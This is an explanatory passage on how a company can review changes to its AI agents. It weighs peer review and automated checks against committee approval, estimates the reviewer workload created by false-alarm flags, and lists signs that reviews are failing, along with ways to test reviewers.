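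### Whether automatic checks and peer review are enough

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises organisations to replace outside approval of individual changes with review by a colleague, supported by automated tests. Software would flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. The board that used to approve changes would instead help teams coordinate, improve the process, and take part in decisions that trade speed against business risk.

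This suits most changes to an agent. Review by a committee would add little when a greeting has been reworded and has passed every test, and a colleague who works with the courier every day is more likely than a senior manager to spot a bad delivery instruction.

But peer review can decline too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found a smaller effect. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted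 by contributor, so it may come from how a few prolific people work.

A colleague or an automatic test might not have stopped the refund changes. Both usually examine one change at a time, and following the advice to make changes small produces more steps that each look trivial. The shop can rely on automatic checks and colleagues for most individual changes, and save its meetings for proposals that greatly widen the agent's powers and for the regular review of the whole agent.

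### An illustrative week of review

Suppose a company runs several dozen agents and makes 40 changes to them a week. Its software raises two flags per change, and a person needs 15 minutes to examine each flag:

40 × 2 = 80 flags, and 80 × 15 minutes = 20 hours.

Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of their skill scanner's flags were real. At that rate, about 15 of the 80 flags point to real risks, and the other 65 take up about 16 of the 20 hours. The company spends about 82 minutes of review for each real risk it could find. All the inputs are invented except the 18.2%, which comes from pairs of public skills and could be quite different for the company's own changes. Wang and colleagues' confidence interval alone gives a range of 9 to 22 real flags.

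Twenty hours is half of one person's working week, which a company with dozens of agents can probably spare. If the number of changes tripled, the work would take 60 hours. The same staff would have five minutes for each flag.

The false alarms also make careless reviewing hard to detect. A reviewer who dismissed all 80 flags without reading them would be right about 82% of the time, and it might be months before anyone noticed. Better software helps more than telling reviewers to concentrate. If the software could remove half of the false flags without losing any real ones, the work would fall to about 12 hours. Someone would still have to check a sample of the removed flags, because the time saved wouldn't show whether the filter had discarded real risks too.

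### Signs that a review is failing

The company can watch for several signs, most of which also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything. | Proposers fix weak changes beforehand. | How many changes did reviewers alter or send back? |
| Most approvals take seconds and have no comment. | The changes are trivial. | Does a second reviewer agree on a random sample? |
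| Temporary changes stay after their end date. | Someone extended them without updating the record. | Who still needs each one, and who approved the extension? |
| Many changes use the emergency route. | There was a serious outage. | How many could have waited a day? |
| Staff discover a change only after an incident. | A supplier made it without notice. | Why did the comparison with the record miss it? |
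| Changes wait longer and longer for approval. | A reviewer is on holiday. | Are people splitting or relabelling changes to avoid the queue? |

The FCA's figures offer a rough comparison for emergency changes, which made up 3% to 5% of all changes in its sample but almost 20% at some firms. Temporary changes need particular attention because people stop seeing them as changes. Primatech's list of typical forms of creeping change includes informal fixes that become permanent and safety devices that someone bypasses during a fault and never reconnects.

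The company should not turn these signs into targets. If it told reviewers to reject one change in ten, they would find one to reject, and that change might well be harmless.

The company can test the reviewers more directly by occasionally submitting a deliberately flawed change, with someone ready to block it before release. One such change could raise a refund limit while another removes the list that the limit relies on. If reviewers approve a flawed change, the company finds out without losing money. If they stop all of the first ten, they could still be missing up to 26% of such changes, by the same 95% bound that applies to tests of the agent. The company therefore needs to keep submitting them.
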